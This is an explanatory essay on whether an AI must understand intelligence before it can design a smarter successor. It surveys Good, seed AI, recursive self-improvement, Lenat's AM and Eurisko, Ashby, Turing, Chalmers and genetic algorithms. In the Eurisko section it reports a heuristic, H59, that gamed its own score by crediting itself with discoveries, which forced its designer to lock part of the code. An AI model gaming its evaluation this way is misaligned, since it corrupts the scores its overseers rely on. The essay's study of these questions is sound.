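# The bootstrapping problem: must a system understand intelligence before it can design a more intelligent one?

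## The question, and what "understanding intelligence" can mean

The bootstrapping problem is an objection to the idea that an artificial intelligence could begin to improve its own design. People who expect such a process usually picture a chain in which one AI system designs a slightly more intelligent one, the new system does the same, and so on until the result far exceeds human ability. The objection is that this chain may never begin, because the first system may have no workable way to design a better one. It would seem to need some knowledge of what makes systems intelligent, and its human makers may have none to pass on. It could instead try out changes and keep whichever ones helped. But if it is already near human level, each trial may mean building and running another mind of about that level, and all the trials together could be too expensive for anyone to run.

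### Good's argument and what it takes for granted

The idea of the chain comes mainly from I. J. Good, a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing on early computers. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Since people designed it, it could presumably design machines better than itself, and its successors could do the same. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

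Good's argument depends largely on his definition. He stipulates a machine that is better than any person at designing AI and then draws the consequence, without showing how a machine could acquire that skill. That is fair enough if the aim is to show what would follow from having such a machine, but the definition excludes every weaker one. It therefore doesn't cover the question of whether a machine that only matches a competent engineer could design one better than itself.

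Good expected people to build the first ultraintelligent machine. His paper opens by saying that its designers will need to "understand more about the human brain or human thought or both", and much of the paper is a theory of how groups of neurons might carry memory and meaning. He also guessed that if people could build a machine of ordinary intellectual attainments, one costing twice as much would probably be ultraintelligent. In his account, then, human designers with a larger budget take machines from ordinary intelligence to ultraintelligence, which is the step where a self-improving system would have to start.

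His earlier papers have the same gap. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) says the explosion begins once someone has designed a "good enough" machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, and put it to work on a better one. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) describes the approach in more detail. Engineers first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. They then build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a little more. They educate it, "teach it its own construction", and ask it for a larger and more economical machine. Good gives only half a sentence to how a machine that knows its own construction would come to know how to build a better one.

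### Seed AI and recursive self-improvement

Later writers called the first link a seed AI, meaning the first AI system able to start improving its own design, perhaps from below human level. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, coined the term in 1998. Accounts differ on how capable the seed has to be. In a 2017 critique of the idea of an intelligence explosion, François Chollet, who created the Keras deep-learning library, described a seed AI as having general problem-solving abilities slightly beyond those of humans. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published that year by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky accepts this as more or less what he had meant. But *Seed AI*, an Alignment Forum wiki article by prhodes, Dixon-Luinenburg and colleagues, describes a program that starts with "a minimal intelligence" and reaches human level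 over many iterations.

A seed that is slightly better than people at everything is also slightly better at AI research, so it can at least continue the work human researchers were doing. A seed of minimal intelligence doesn't start with that ability.

In recursive self-improvement, each improved system helps to make the next improvement. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, distinguishes it from two weaker kinds of self-change. A computer virus that rewrites its own code to escape detection modifies itself without getting any better. A program that tunes its own parameters does get better, but the gains soon shrink and its underlying method stays the same. Yampolskiy reserves "recursive" for a system that gets better at improving itself, and in 2015 he knew of no working example.

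More recent usage is looser. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from cases where people still do almost all the work to cases where AI does all of it, including cases where the gains soon fizzle out. By that standard, recursive self-improvement has already begun in a small way, since AI systems help to write the code for new AI systems. The bootstrapping problem concerns only systems that have to find the improvements themselves, so it doesn't apply where human researchers supply the ideas.

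### The objection in five steps

The objection is easier to assess as an explicit argument:

1. To make a more intelligent successor, a system must find a change that raises intelligence.
2. It finds such changes either from a theory of intelligence (an account of what makes systems intelligent that would let a designer predict which changes raise intelligence) or by trying changes and testing the results.
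3. The first system has no such theory, because its makers had none to give it.
4. Trying and testing needs a general intelligence measure, meaning a score that tracks ability across all kinds of task. It also needs the running of many human-level agents, systems that match a person across intellectual tasks. This costs too much.
5. So the first system cannot start.

Premise 1 is nearly a truism, except that a system might become more capable simply by getting more hardware. Good pointed out that a machine unwilling to design its own replacement could still improve itself by acquiring new equipment. Yampolskiy does not count such growth as recursive self-improvement, because extra memory leaves a system no better at improving itself. That reasoning seems hasty. If Good was right that doubling the budget could turn an ordinary machine into an extraordinary one, the larger machine would also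 be a better AI designer. How much more capable a system becomes through size alone is an empirical question, and the objection holds only if the answer is "not enough".

Premise 2 looks exhaustive, and something like it appears in the technical literature. Yampolskiy distinguishes two ways of discovering improvements. The first is brute force, searching every possible program up to some length for one that is provably better. This would work in theory but is hopeless in practice. The second is scientific competence, which the system would use to engineer and test its own replacement. He says the field's fundamental open problem is whether any system can deliberately invent a more capable one.

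But his second way mixes the two halves of premise 2, as research generally does. Good expected his machine to be designed through "successive approximation, using speculation, theory, and experiment". Similarly, *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017) attributes progress to applying tools and understanding to build better tools and improve understanding, and explicitly not to simulating a population of humans. If a partial theory can rule out most of the bad candidates, the system needs neither a full theory nor a full search, and premises 3 and 4 could both be true without ruling out a combination of the two.

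A sceptic can answer that partial theories fail just where they matter. *Why I am skeptical of an intelligence explosion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that evolution and intelligence both depend on dumb luck for genuine novelty, and that a dramatic gain in intelligence would require genuine novelty. One reader objected that much innovation is engineering from known physical laws. The post gives little evidence on how much progress in any field came from luck, so the sceptic's answer is better treated as a possibility than as a finding.

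The "because" in premise 3 assumes that a system cannot learn more about intelligence than its makers could tell it. The premise is also hard to reconcile with the existence of the first system. If the makers built an intelligent machine without a theory of intelligence, their method did not require one, and it is natural to ask why the machine could not take the same method further. Good noticed part of this in 1959. He wrote that it seems one can hardly hope to imitate intelligence without accurately understanding what it is, but that this impression is "not logically watertight", since it may be possible to copy the structure of the brain without understanding it. The defender of premise 3 has a good reply to the case of copying, which is that a perfect copy of a brain is only as intelligent as the original and gives no hint about what to change next. It is much less clear whether other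 ways of building AI without a theory also stop near human level.

Premise 4 makes two claims, one about measurement and one about cost. *Levels of AI self improvement* points out that improvement is impossible to quantify without a measure. General-purpose software is hard to measure because a change may help in one area and do harm in another, so nobody can easily tell whether the new version is better overall. The claim about cost applies mainly to systems near human level. Candidates far below that level may be cheap to run, so a weak seed AI could afford many trials but would have little competence to guide them, while a strong one would have the competence but face much higher costs.

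Because premise 4 is about price, it follows only that the first system cannot start at a price anyone would pay. That is weaker than saying it cannot start at all, and it becomes weaker as computing gets cheaper.

### Three things "understand" can mean

The objection is that a system must understand intelligence before it can design a more intelligent one. "Understand" has several meanings here, and the breeding of farm animals helps to separate two of them. In the eighteenth century, English breeders such as Robert Bakewell produced sheep that fattened faster by mating their best animals, generation after generation. None of these breeders could have explained why the method worked, since Gregor Mendel did not publish his experiments on inheritance until 1866. They had know-how, which is skill at producing and recognising improvements without a theory that explains them. A theory of inheritance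 lets a geneticist predict the result of a cross before anyone has made it.

Self-knowledge is a separate matter, meaning a system's usable description of its own design. A person can now pay a laboratory to sequence nearly all of their genome, which gives them a very detailed description of how they are built. But hardly anyone with this description could say which letters to change to have a more intelligent child.

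The Alignment Forum's wiki defines a seed AI as a program that understands the purpose, syntax and architecture of its own code. Good's teachers were to give the machine the same self-knowledge by teaching it how it was built. Software can easily get part of this by reading its own files, but usable knowledge is harder to get. *Why I am skeptical of an intelligence explosion* questions whether any level of intelligence can handle its own complexity efficiently, given that many people cannot cope with the complexity of a worm's brain. However, an engineer can improve one part of a machine without keeping the whole machine in mind, so a system might not need complete self-knowledge to start. Complete self-knowledge would also not be enough, just as the genome is not enough. A system could know everything about how it is built and still not know which change would make it more intelligent. Giving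 the machine its own blueprints therefore does not answer Premise 3, which is about the missing theory.

Know-how is the sense of "understanding" that poses the biggest problem for the objection. In 1959 Good recalled that one of the best breast-stroke swimmers at his school, an exceptionally intelligent boy, could not put into words what he did in the water. Good added that some swimming instructors throw novices in and others may begin with lessons in hydrodynamics, and he favoured a middle course. If designing AI resembles swimming, a system could be good at it without having any theory of it.

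It would need to be able to both produce improvements and recognise them, though. Zitong Yang, who defended a Stanford dissertation on self-improving AI in March 2026, told Der Spiegel (2026) in June that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that AI is not yet good enough at evaluating its own results.

The sheep breeders could see which animals were fatter, and a failed cross wasted little more than some grazing. A self-improving system may lack both advantages. The breeders' success shows that improvement can come before theory, but they were much more intelligent than the sheep, so it does not show that a designer can improve on itself.

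### Where the four views part

Distinguishing these senses of "understand" shows where the main positions on the bootstrapping problem disagree. Those who hold that understanding must come first defend the argument as it stands. They take "understand" to mean having a theory of intelligence. They hold that know-how is not enough to design a system more intelligent than its designer, and that self-improvement cannot begin until someone has the theory.

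Others think that variation and selection can replace a theory of intelligence, so they grant premise 3 and deny premise 4. A genetic algorithm varies a population of candidates, scores them, keeps the best and repeats. It doesn't require an explanation of why the best candidates succeed, and on this view the candidates need not be entire human-level agents. Good already held that artificial selection had an advantage over natural evolution, which is "extremely wasteful and blind", because people can control artificial selection intelligently.

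If learning supplies the knowledge, the problem is with premise 3. A system that learns from data can acquire knowledge, or at least know-how, that its makers never wrote down and perhaps never had. Good thought a neural network could similarly learn meaning in language through reward and punishment, without anyone first solving the problems of semantics.

Finally, others think that self-improvement eventually stops in systems below some threshold of capability. They accept the argument only for these weaker systems, so for them the answer depends on whether the first system is above the threshold. They also require more than a single improvement, since a system might find one, then a smaller one, and then none.

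### Two neighbouring questions

Whether people can build human-level AI is a separate question. Someone could be confident that they can and still think the machine would be unable to make itself more intelligent, because it would know as little about intelligence as its makers did. The two questions are connected only if the seed starts below human level, since self-improvement would then be one way to reach human-level AI. Yampolskiy notes that early computer scientists often saw it as the easier way.

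The speed of improvement is also a separate question, although much of the literature on intelligence explosions is about it. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues that the central issue is the returns a system gets from reinvesting its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. He compares this to the chain reaction in a nuclear pile, which dies away if each neutron leads to fewer than one other on average and grows if it leads to more than one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats the same issue with the equation dA/dt = f(A), where A is the AI's capability and f(A) is the rate at which capability grows at that level. In the simplest version, f(A) = kA^r, where k is a positive constant. Growth is exponential if r is 1 and slower than exponential if r is below 1. If r is above 1, capability goes to infinity in a finite time.

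Runaway growth in the general equation also requires f(A) to be greater than zero at every level from the starting point A₀ upwards. The bootstrapping problem is the doubt about whether this holds at A₀. If a system at A₀, working alone, can find no improvement, then f(A₀) = 0 and its capability stays at A₀, however fast it would have grown at higher levels. The simple version cannot represent this case, because kA^r is positive for any system with some capability.

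## The view that a designer must understand intelligence first

People who think understanding has to come first disagree about what follows. Some conclude that a machine will be unable to improve itself. Others still expect an intelligence explosion, because they think the first human-level AI will be able to gain whatever understanding it needs.

### A machine that can do its makers' job

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) take the optimistic side. Both were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities. They say the "one absolute prerequisite" for an explosion is that the AGI must be able to understand its own design. They think a human-level AGI would meet it almost by definition, because it would have every kind of intelligence that people have, and by the time it exists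 some people will understand how to design an AGI.

They add that ordinary human ability is not enough to start the explosion. A machine that could run a household might be useless in a research laboratory, as most people would be. They therefore say the explosion starts on the day a well-qualified AGI "turns up for work" at a laboratory that builds AGI.

The weak step is the assumption that the makers will understand what they have made. The futurist Peter Bishop attacked it in a printed reply when Loosemore and Goertzel republished the article as a book chapter in 2012. He wrote that people do not understand their own design and might build an AGI without understanding that either, for instance as a very large neural network. A machine that merely matched its makers would then understand its own workings no better than they do. Loosemore and Goertzel could answer that a machine as good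 as the best researchers can study the problem as well as they can, but this changes the prerequisite from understanding its design at the start to being able to work it out.

They also suggest that if its own software proves too complex, the AGI can develop faster hardware instead, and they would count a thousandfold gain in speed as an explosion. This is hard to reconcile with calling self-understanding an absolute prerequisite, since a machine that speeds itself up needs to understand chips but not intelligence.

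### Parts that work only together

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, argues that intelligence has no single source. If it had one, a designer might find it by luck and then strengthen it. Yudkowsky describes a mind as a "supersystem" of many interdependent subsystems, each with an internal function, much as the heart supplies the rest of the body with oxygen. Removing the heart kills a person rather than making them slightly less efficient. He blames many of AI's failures on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle will explain everything a mind does. Knowing such a principle would not be enough to build a mind, just as someone who knows that bicycles consist of atoms still has to find out which atoms to use and where to put them.

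He uses a calculation to show why this is a problem for blind changes. Suppose an eye needs five genes, for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, and each gene occurs independently in 20% of a population. The chance that one individual has all five is 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125. With ten such genes, it would be about 1 in 10 million. If an incomplete set is useless, random variation will almost never produce anything worth keeping. A human designer can do better by planning several new components as one upgrade, even if none would help alone.

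Yudkowsky uses the figure to explain why complex adaptations are nearly universal within a species, not to show how hard it is to evolve an eye, which it doesn't measure. His explanation is that a gene that depends on other genes can spread only once those are already common. Natural selection can therefore build an interdependent system if each addition is useful when it arrives, but it cannot make a jump that requires several parts to change at once. His account counts against a self-improving AI only if the next improvement is a jump of this kind, and the account leaves that open.

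Yudkowsky does not require the machine to have a complete theory either. He expects a successful project to begin with a primitive set of subsystems that already work together, and he thinks whatever intelligence they have can then help build the rest. In his view, most of the early understanding has to come from the human designers.

### What sceptics think a machine could not find

Alexander Kruel, who argued on LessWrong against confident predictions of an intelligence explosion, doubted that a machine would know what to look for. Before spending resources on improving itself, a rational machine should estimate the expected utility of doing so, which is the value of each possible result weighted by its probability. Kruel thought no system could make this estimate for a level of intelligence above its own, where a level is roughly the gap between chimpanzees and humans. The system would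 not know where the next level lies among all possible designs, how to recognise an insight that leads there, or how much time and money the search would take.

Kruel did not think speed would solve this. He doubted that a Babylonian mathematician whose brain ran a million times faster would have invented place-value notation within days, or quantum physics soon afterwards. The first example is mistaken, since the Babylonians already had a place-value notation, in base 60. The second is still a problem for Loosemore and Goertzel's fallback, because quantum physics also required experiments and instruments, which faster thinking alone would not have supplied.

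One reply to Kruel was that a system can always assign probabilities, even when it knows very little. It could give 50% to each of three assumptions: that a large improvement is within its resources, that it can come soon enough, and that it would be as useful as it seems. If these are independent, the chance that all three hold is one in eight, and a large enough benefit would justify the attempt. That may be a good reason to start searching, but a probability assigned in ignorance doesn't help the system decide where to search, which is the guidance Kruel thought was missing.

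Kruel's argument has a bigger gap. He accepts that a system could find small improvements, on the scale of the difference between an average person and Marilyn vos Savant, a columnist famous for her very high IQ score. The system could test these by experiment or guided evolution, and it needs only one to start. Kruel questions whether many small steps would ever add up to a higher level of intelligence, but that concerns how far the process would go. He also considers only the improvements that the first system could find, and each improved system could presumably find a few more.

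Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves made a better-known argument in *Technology Review* in October 2011. They disputed the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that a "singularity", a period of runaway technological change driven by machine intelligence, would arrive in about 2045. Allen and Greaves said that a singularity would require much more capable software as well as faster hardware, and that building such software would require "a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition". AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks their argument into steps and lists three ways to get the software: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves expected none of these to succeed by 2045.

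Their main reason was what they called the complexity brake. As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they usually need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so progress becomes harder. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* recounts their comparison of the brain to a bird. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because that also requires knowing how the parts work together.

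Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, answered Allen by arguing that the genome limits how complex the brain's design can be. He estimated that the compressed genome holds about 50 million bytes, roughly half of them concerning the brain, which is less than many existing software systems. He concluded that the brain must repeat a modest number of patterns many times. This limits how much there is to learn, but it doesn't show that learning it is easy, because a short program can behave in ways that are very hard to predict. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued instead that people can scan and simulate a system without understanding it. But the resulting simulation, like the copied brain that Good considered, would give no hint about what to change next.

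Even if Allen and Greaves were right, their argument would do little to support the bootstrapping objection. If nobody can write human-level software without a deep theory of cognition, then whoever does write it will have such a theory and can give it to the machine. The complexity brake would delay the first human-level AI, perhaps by a long time, but that AI would start with much of the knowledge that the objection says it lacks. The objection works only if people build human-level AI without such a theory and that AI cannot design a more intelligent system without one.

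The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman gives a more recent version of the sceptical view in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), written in October after OpenAI had released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts. He accepts that many of the recent results are correct and that some AI systems now improve parts of their own machinery. But he expects that, for the foreseeable future, any major improvement in AI that requires new ideas or a fundamental change of design will come from people.

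His main reason is that current systems improve by optimizing objectives that people give them. Training usually lowers a loss function, a number that measures how far a system's output is from what its trainers want. Klainerman asks what the loss function would be for discovering calculus or quantum mechanics. He also compares AI with attempts to make living cells from ordinary chemicals. Chemists can produce many of the components, but reactions that work separately may fail when other compounds are present, and nobody has combined them into a system that sustains itself. Yudkowsky makes the same point about interdependent parts but forecasts the opposite outcome.

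Natural selection shaped human brains through survival and reproduction, without a loss function for calculus, yet some of those brains invented it. This is an awkward answer to Klainerman's question about calculus, since pressure towards one goal can evidently produce an ability to reach others. Klainerman might reject the comparison, because he believes that the mind explores a reality beyond the physical world. His conclusion would then depend on that belief, and the point about loss functions would add little support. His forecast also leaves room for improvements that need no fundamentally new idea, and like Kruel's small steps, these could be enough for a start.

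### AM and Eurisko

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, spent years on programs meant to discover things, including better ways of discovering things. The first was AM, which appeared in 1976 and looked for new mathematical concepts. It used 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, some for proposing new concepts and others for judging whether a concept was interesting. *The Nature of Heuristics* calls such rules "compiled hindsight". AM started with a few ideas about finite sets and developed concepts of arithmetic from them.

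AM stored each concept as a short piece of Lisp code that tested whether something was an example of the concept. It made new concepts by altering this code. For instance, the test for a set of sets checks that a thing is a set and that everything in it is a set. Replacing "set" with "list" gives a test for a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Such changes often worked at first. But as AM built concepts out of earlier concepts, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the same kinds of change rarely produced anything useful. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, attribute AM's limits to its inability to find new heuristics for the fields it had opened up.

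Lenat's remedy was a second program, Eurisko, in which heuristics were concepts too, so that they could alter one another. In his 1983 paper *EURISKO*, Lenat reports that the early results were terrible "time after time", though the extension had seemed simple. He came to think that mathematics had been a lucky choice of subject for AM. Lisp is so close to mathematics that a small change to a Lisp definition tends to make a small, meaningful change to a mathematical idea. Heuristics have no such relation to Lisp. Each had a condition and an action, and in many, one or the other ran to more than a page of code, which a random change would usually break.

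Over about six years Lenat divided the heuristics into dozens of small labelled "slots", each for one type of test or action. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and changes began to produce working rules again. Lenat and Brown concluded that the form of a representation should mirror its meaning, so that a simple change to the form makes a sensible change to the meaning.

Eurisko revised its own heuristics, including one called H12, which first checked whether several conditions all held. Because H12 had often succeeded, another heuristic led Eurisko to generalize it by replacing the "and" between the conditions with "or". The new version passed the check far more often but was relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and generated several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One rule that lasted prohibited replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's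 condition.

Eurisko's most famous success came in a tournament of Traveller, a war game in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand, along with a starting fleet of twenty large ships, similar to what most human players would bring. Eurisko varied the fleet, simulated battles lasting 2 to 30 minutes each, and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules, which guided further changes. After about 1,300 hours of computing, it had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. The fleet won the American championship in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with ships that were mostly fast and had no armour. Lenat told the journalist George Johnson that he had never played the game by hand.

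Lenat was more involved than this suggests. After every twelve hours or so of computing, he reviewed the results, deleted heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked, so someone who understood the task was filtering the search throughout. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the victory and Eurisko 40%, and wrote that neither could have won alone. In mathematics, Eurisko examined about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours and produced 11 valuable new heuristics, but none was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory.

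Eurisko's changes to itself are the results that bear most directly on the bootstrapping problem. Lenat stored the program's control code in a form that Eurisko could modify, hoping it would make useful changes. Its changes to that code "always resulted in bugs", which he attributed to the program's poor grasp of programming and learning. Eurisko occasionally sped up other parts of its code by substituting a faster Lisp function, but most such substitutions were errors. Lenat compared a large program to something in unstable equilibrium, made of thousands of pieces and upset by almost any random change.

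Eurisko's scoring also failed at times. A heuristic called H59 quickly reached nearly the highest possible value, and Lenat eventually found that it was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko produced a promising conjecture. To prevent this kind of interference, he had to put a small part of the code where Eurisko could not modify it. One of the first heuristics Eurisko deleted was a rule that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be removed.

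Lenat later changed his diagnosis again. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), he and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, argued that AM and Eurisko had used up the small store of knowledge they began with. They held that people and machines learn at the edge of what they already know, often by analogy with something familiar, so a system that knows little will learn slowly and soon run out of things to learn. They proposed entering a huge amount of everyday knowledge by hand. Past some threshold, they expected, the system could learn more by reading and eventually make discoveries of its own. Lenat had begun this work in 1984 with the Cyc project.

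The competing diagnoses are hard to assess. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies that could show why it succeeded and then stalled. He noted that Lenat himself had given two different explanations. Haase did re-examine the work in *Discovery Systems* (1987), and agreed that the form and meaning of a representation must be closely linked. But Yudkowsky found that later AI projects had hardly reused Eurisko's design, and guessed that this was because Eurisko was complex and its code was unpublished.

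The proposed diagnoses are missing heuristics, an unsuitable notation and too few facts about the world, not the lack of a theory of intelligence. The nearest thing to such a theory is Lenat's own discovery that heuristics should be broken into small slots. This was a real but modest insight into how to make a discovery program better. Eurisko could then take it further, defining about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found.

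### From "a theory would help" to "a theory is necessary"

Both sides can agree that a theory of intelligence would help a designer. The question is whether a designer could succeed without one. Let h be the fraction of attempted changes that are improvements, and let c be the resources needed to try one change. If the attempts are independent, finding an improvement takes 1/h attempts on average and uses c/h in resources. A theory raises h by ruling out bad changes in advance. It is necessary only if, without it, c/h is more than any designer has available.

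Lenat reasoned similarly about Eurisko's work on computer chips, where about one in 500 plausible candidates was an interesting device. He wrote that if the rate had been one in a billion, the task would not have suited automation "in the 1980s".

Some ways to raise h require much less than a theory. Lenat used Eurisko to simulate animals that competed and reproduced with mutations. When the mutations were random, there was almost no progress. Eurisko then began to record which traits had changed together in successful animals, and to make those traits more likely to change together again. Progress became rapid. In a single generation an animal might gain thicker fur, more fat, a whiter coat and smaller ears. These coordinated changes, of a kind Yudkowsky thought required foresight, came from a record of past successes, without any account of why fat and fur belong together. The paper gives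 no figures for this experiment and the animals were very simple, so the experiment shows only that the method is possible. The method also needs some successes to learn from before it can help.

The history of technology has examples on both sides. Steam engines, like Bakewell's sheep, improved for decades before anyone had a theory of them. By contrast, it is hard to imagine anyone building an atomic bomb by tinkering with uranium before physicists knew about nuclear fission. The view that understanding must come first depends on intelligence being more like the bomb. The best evidence for this is that a mind's parts depend on one another and that Eurisko failed to improve its own control code. But evolution produced human brains without understanding anything, so understanding cannot be necessary in every case. That leaves the narrower claim that an AI working without a theory would need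 too many resources.

Even if that is so, a machine that matched the best human researchers could look for the theory before making any change to itself. A seed AI well below human level couldn't do this, so it would have to find its first improvements by some less demanding method.

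## The view that variation and selection can do the work instead

The least demanding method is to make changes without knowing which will help, and keep the ones that do. The designer needs only a way to produce varied candidates and a test that ranks them. If that is enough, premise 3 is true but not an obstacle, because the first system could start without a theory of intelligence.

### Ashby's amplifier

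W. Ross Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, argued that people of ordinary ability could build a machine to solve problems beyond the human intellect. Ashby was a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. He thought that new ideas were easy to produce. He calculated that if someone reads the left and right turns of colliding molecules as a binary code, every cubic centimetre of air spells out a given 13-symbol equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. The ability to pick out the right equations is much scarcer. For example, a child who learns mathematics writes down fewer equations than before because they stop writing the wrong ones.

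Ashby argued that a machine can do more than its designer can, even though it selects only what it was built to select, because selection can happen in two stages. A gardener chooses a sieve, and the sieve then separates the stones from the soil. Information theory measures the selection at each stage in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so choosing one of N equally likely things takes log₂ N bits. In Ashby's example, a small selection leads to a much larger one. A man hesitates between the only two plumbers he knows and settles on one, which takes 1 bit. His secretary then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, which takes 15.6 bits.

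Ashby had already built a machine on this principle. His Homeostat consisted of four boxes that acted on one another through feedback, each with a needle showing its state. Whenever the needles did not settle in the center, the machine changed its own connections, taking new settings from a table of random numbers, until they did. It had about 300,000 possible combinations, and Ashby had not worked out which would succeed.

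In an earlier article, *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?* (1952), Ashby considered a more general form of the objection, asking whether a machine can show more design than its designer put into it. He answered that it can if it is able to use information from its own experience, in which case the extra design comes from the environment. Turing had expressed a similar idea in a 1946 letter to Ashby, writing that a computer could "try out variations of behaviour and accept or reject them" without any change to the machine itself (quoted in Greif 2018).

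Ashby's argument is a good answer to the claim that no machine can surpass its designer, but it depends on the designer being able to say what counts as success. In his main example, the machine searches for a way to organise society with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income above £500 a year. People can state and check those conditions without knowing how to meet them. It is much less clear that a system could do the same for the condition "more intelligent than I am".

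### Child machines and extendible methods

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed using variation and selection to make an intelligent machine. He estimated that programming an adult mind by hand might take about sixty people fifty years. He suggested instead that an experimenter build a machine like a child's mind, teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared this process to evolution, with the child machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to that structure as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection.

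Turing hoped that his process would be faster than evolution, because survival is a slow way to measure an advantage and an intelligent experimenter should be able to measure it sooner. The experimenter is also not limited to random mutations, since someone who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it. This second advantage requires some understanding, because tracing a weakness to its cause means having a partial theory of the machine. Turing's experimenter is also a person judging something much less intelligent, as Bakewell was when he judged his sheep.

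The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, considers what would happen after such a process reached human level. He calls a method of creating intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it and get more intelligent systems as a result. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible, because having better sex would not make people's children more intelligent. Nor is simulating a brain in software, which has the same limit as Good's copied brain. Artificial evolution does seem extendible, because if variation and selection have produced a human-level system, researchers can improve the algorithm and run it for longer. Chalmers concludes that AI more intelligent than any human would follow within decades, unless a disaster or a decision to stop prevented it.

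This supports the earlier reply to premise 3, that a method which reached human level without a theory might go further without one. But by definition, extending an "extendible" method produces something more intelligent, so the argument depends on whether human-level AI will come from a method of this kind. A search might reach human level and stall. Chalmers allows that people could be at a local maximum, a point from which no easy path leads to greater intelligence, although he finds this implausible. He seems right that a search would be unlikely to stall at exactly the human level, unless something tied it to human beings.

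Chalmers's argument also allows people to extend the method used to create AI, whereas a lone seed AI would have to do this itself. According to The New Atlantis, he said in a talk that the first intelligence in the chain need not be very smart, and that simulated evolution was the most plausible way forward. He is more cautious in his paper, where he grants that evolution might count as an indirect case of less intelligent systems creating more intelligent ones. But he says that humans are the clearest case of a system able to amplify intelligence, and that less intelligent systems may not have this capacity.

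### How a genetic algorithm works

The usual form of artificial evolution is the genetic algorithm, which the computer scientist John Holland did much to popularise. Suppose an engineer wants to design a machine with 20 optional parts.

1. **Encoding.** The engineer represents each possible design as a string of 20 ones and zeros.
2. **Variation.** The computer begins with 100 random strings. In later rounds it makes 100 new ones from the survivors of the round before. It joins the beginning of one survivor to the end of another, which is called crossover, and occasionally flips a digit, which is a mutation.
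3. **Fitness test.** The computer simulates each of the 100 designs and gives it a score.
4. **Selection.** It keeps the 10 designs with the highest scores and discards the other 90.
5. **Repetition.** It goes back to step 2, and stops when the best score is good enough or no longer rises.

Only the identity of the best designs passes from one generation to the next. Keeping 10 of 100 is a one-in-ten choice, so the test supplies at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits per generation. It supplies less if the scores are unreliable, and nothing if every design scores the same. A complete design takes 20 bits to specify, so at 3.3 bits per generation the search needs seven generations and 700 tests. Turing saw a similar limit on teaching by reward and punishment alone, where the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments.

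The figure of 3.3 bits applies to one act of selection, and it is harder to say how fast a whole population can improve. Worden's *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022) restates his 1995 result that natural selection typically adds a small fraction of a bit per generation to any part of an organism. The physicist David MacKay calculated in 1999 that a population can gain information much faster if it mixes its genes, provided each gene contributes separately to fitness. Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007) argued for a low limit but then reported a simulation with mixing in which populations could maintain far more information than he had expected. Mixing helps because crossover can bring together improvements that arose in different ancestors, but only if they are still improvements when combined.

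### Why a little knowledge saves so many tests

The length of a search therefore depends heavily on how the parts work together. The engineer's 20 parts allow 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, designs. Suppose that only one of them works and every other design scores zero, even one with 19 parts right. Failed tests then give no hint of which designs are closer to working, so the search could take all 1,048,576 tests. If the engineer can test each part alone, 40 tests are enough, two for each part. Ashby used a larger example with 1,000 components, each with 100 possible settings. There are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, far too many for any machine to try. But if the machine can choose each setting independently, it has only 100,000 settings to try, and at one a second it will finish in a little over a day.

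Understanding comes in degrees, and a small amount can replace a very large number of tests. If the 20 parts form two groups of ten, and the engineer can test each group alone, the search needs at most 2 × 2¹⁰, or 2,048, tests. With four groups of five, it needs at most 128. The engineer has to know which parts affect one another, but not why any of them works. This is far less than a theory of the machine, but it makes the search hundreds or thousands of times shorter.

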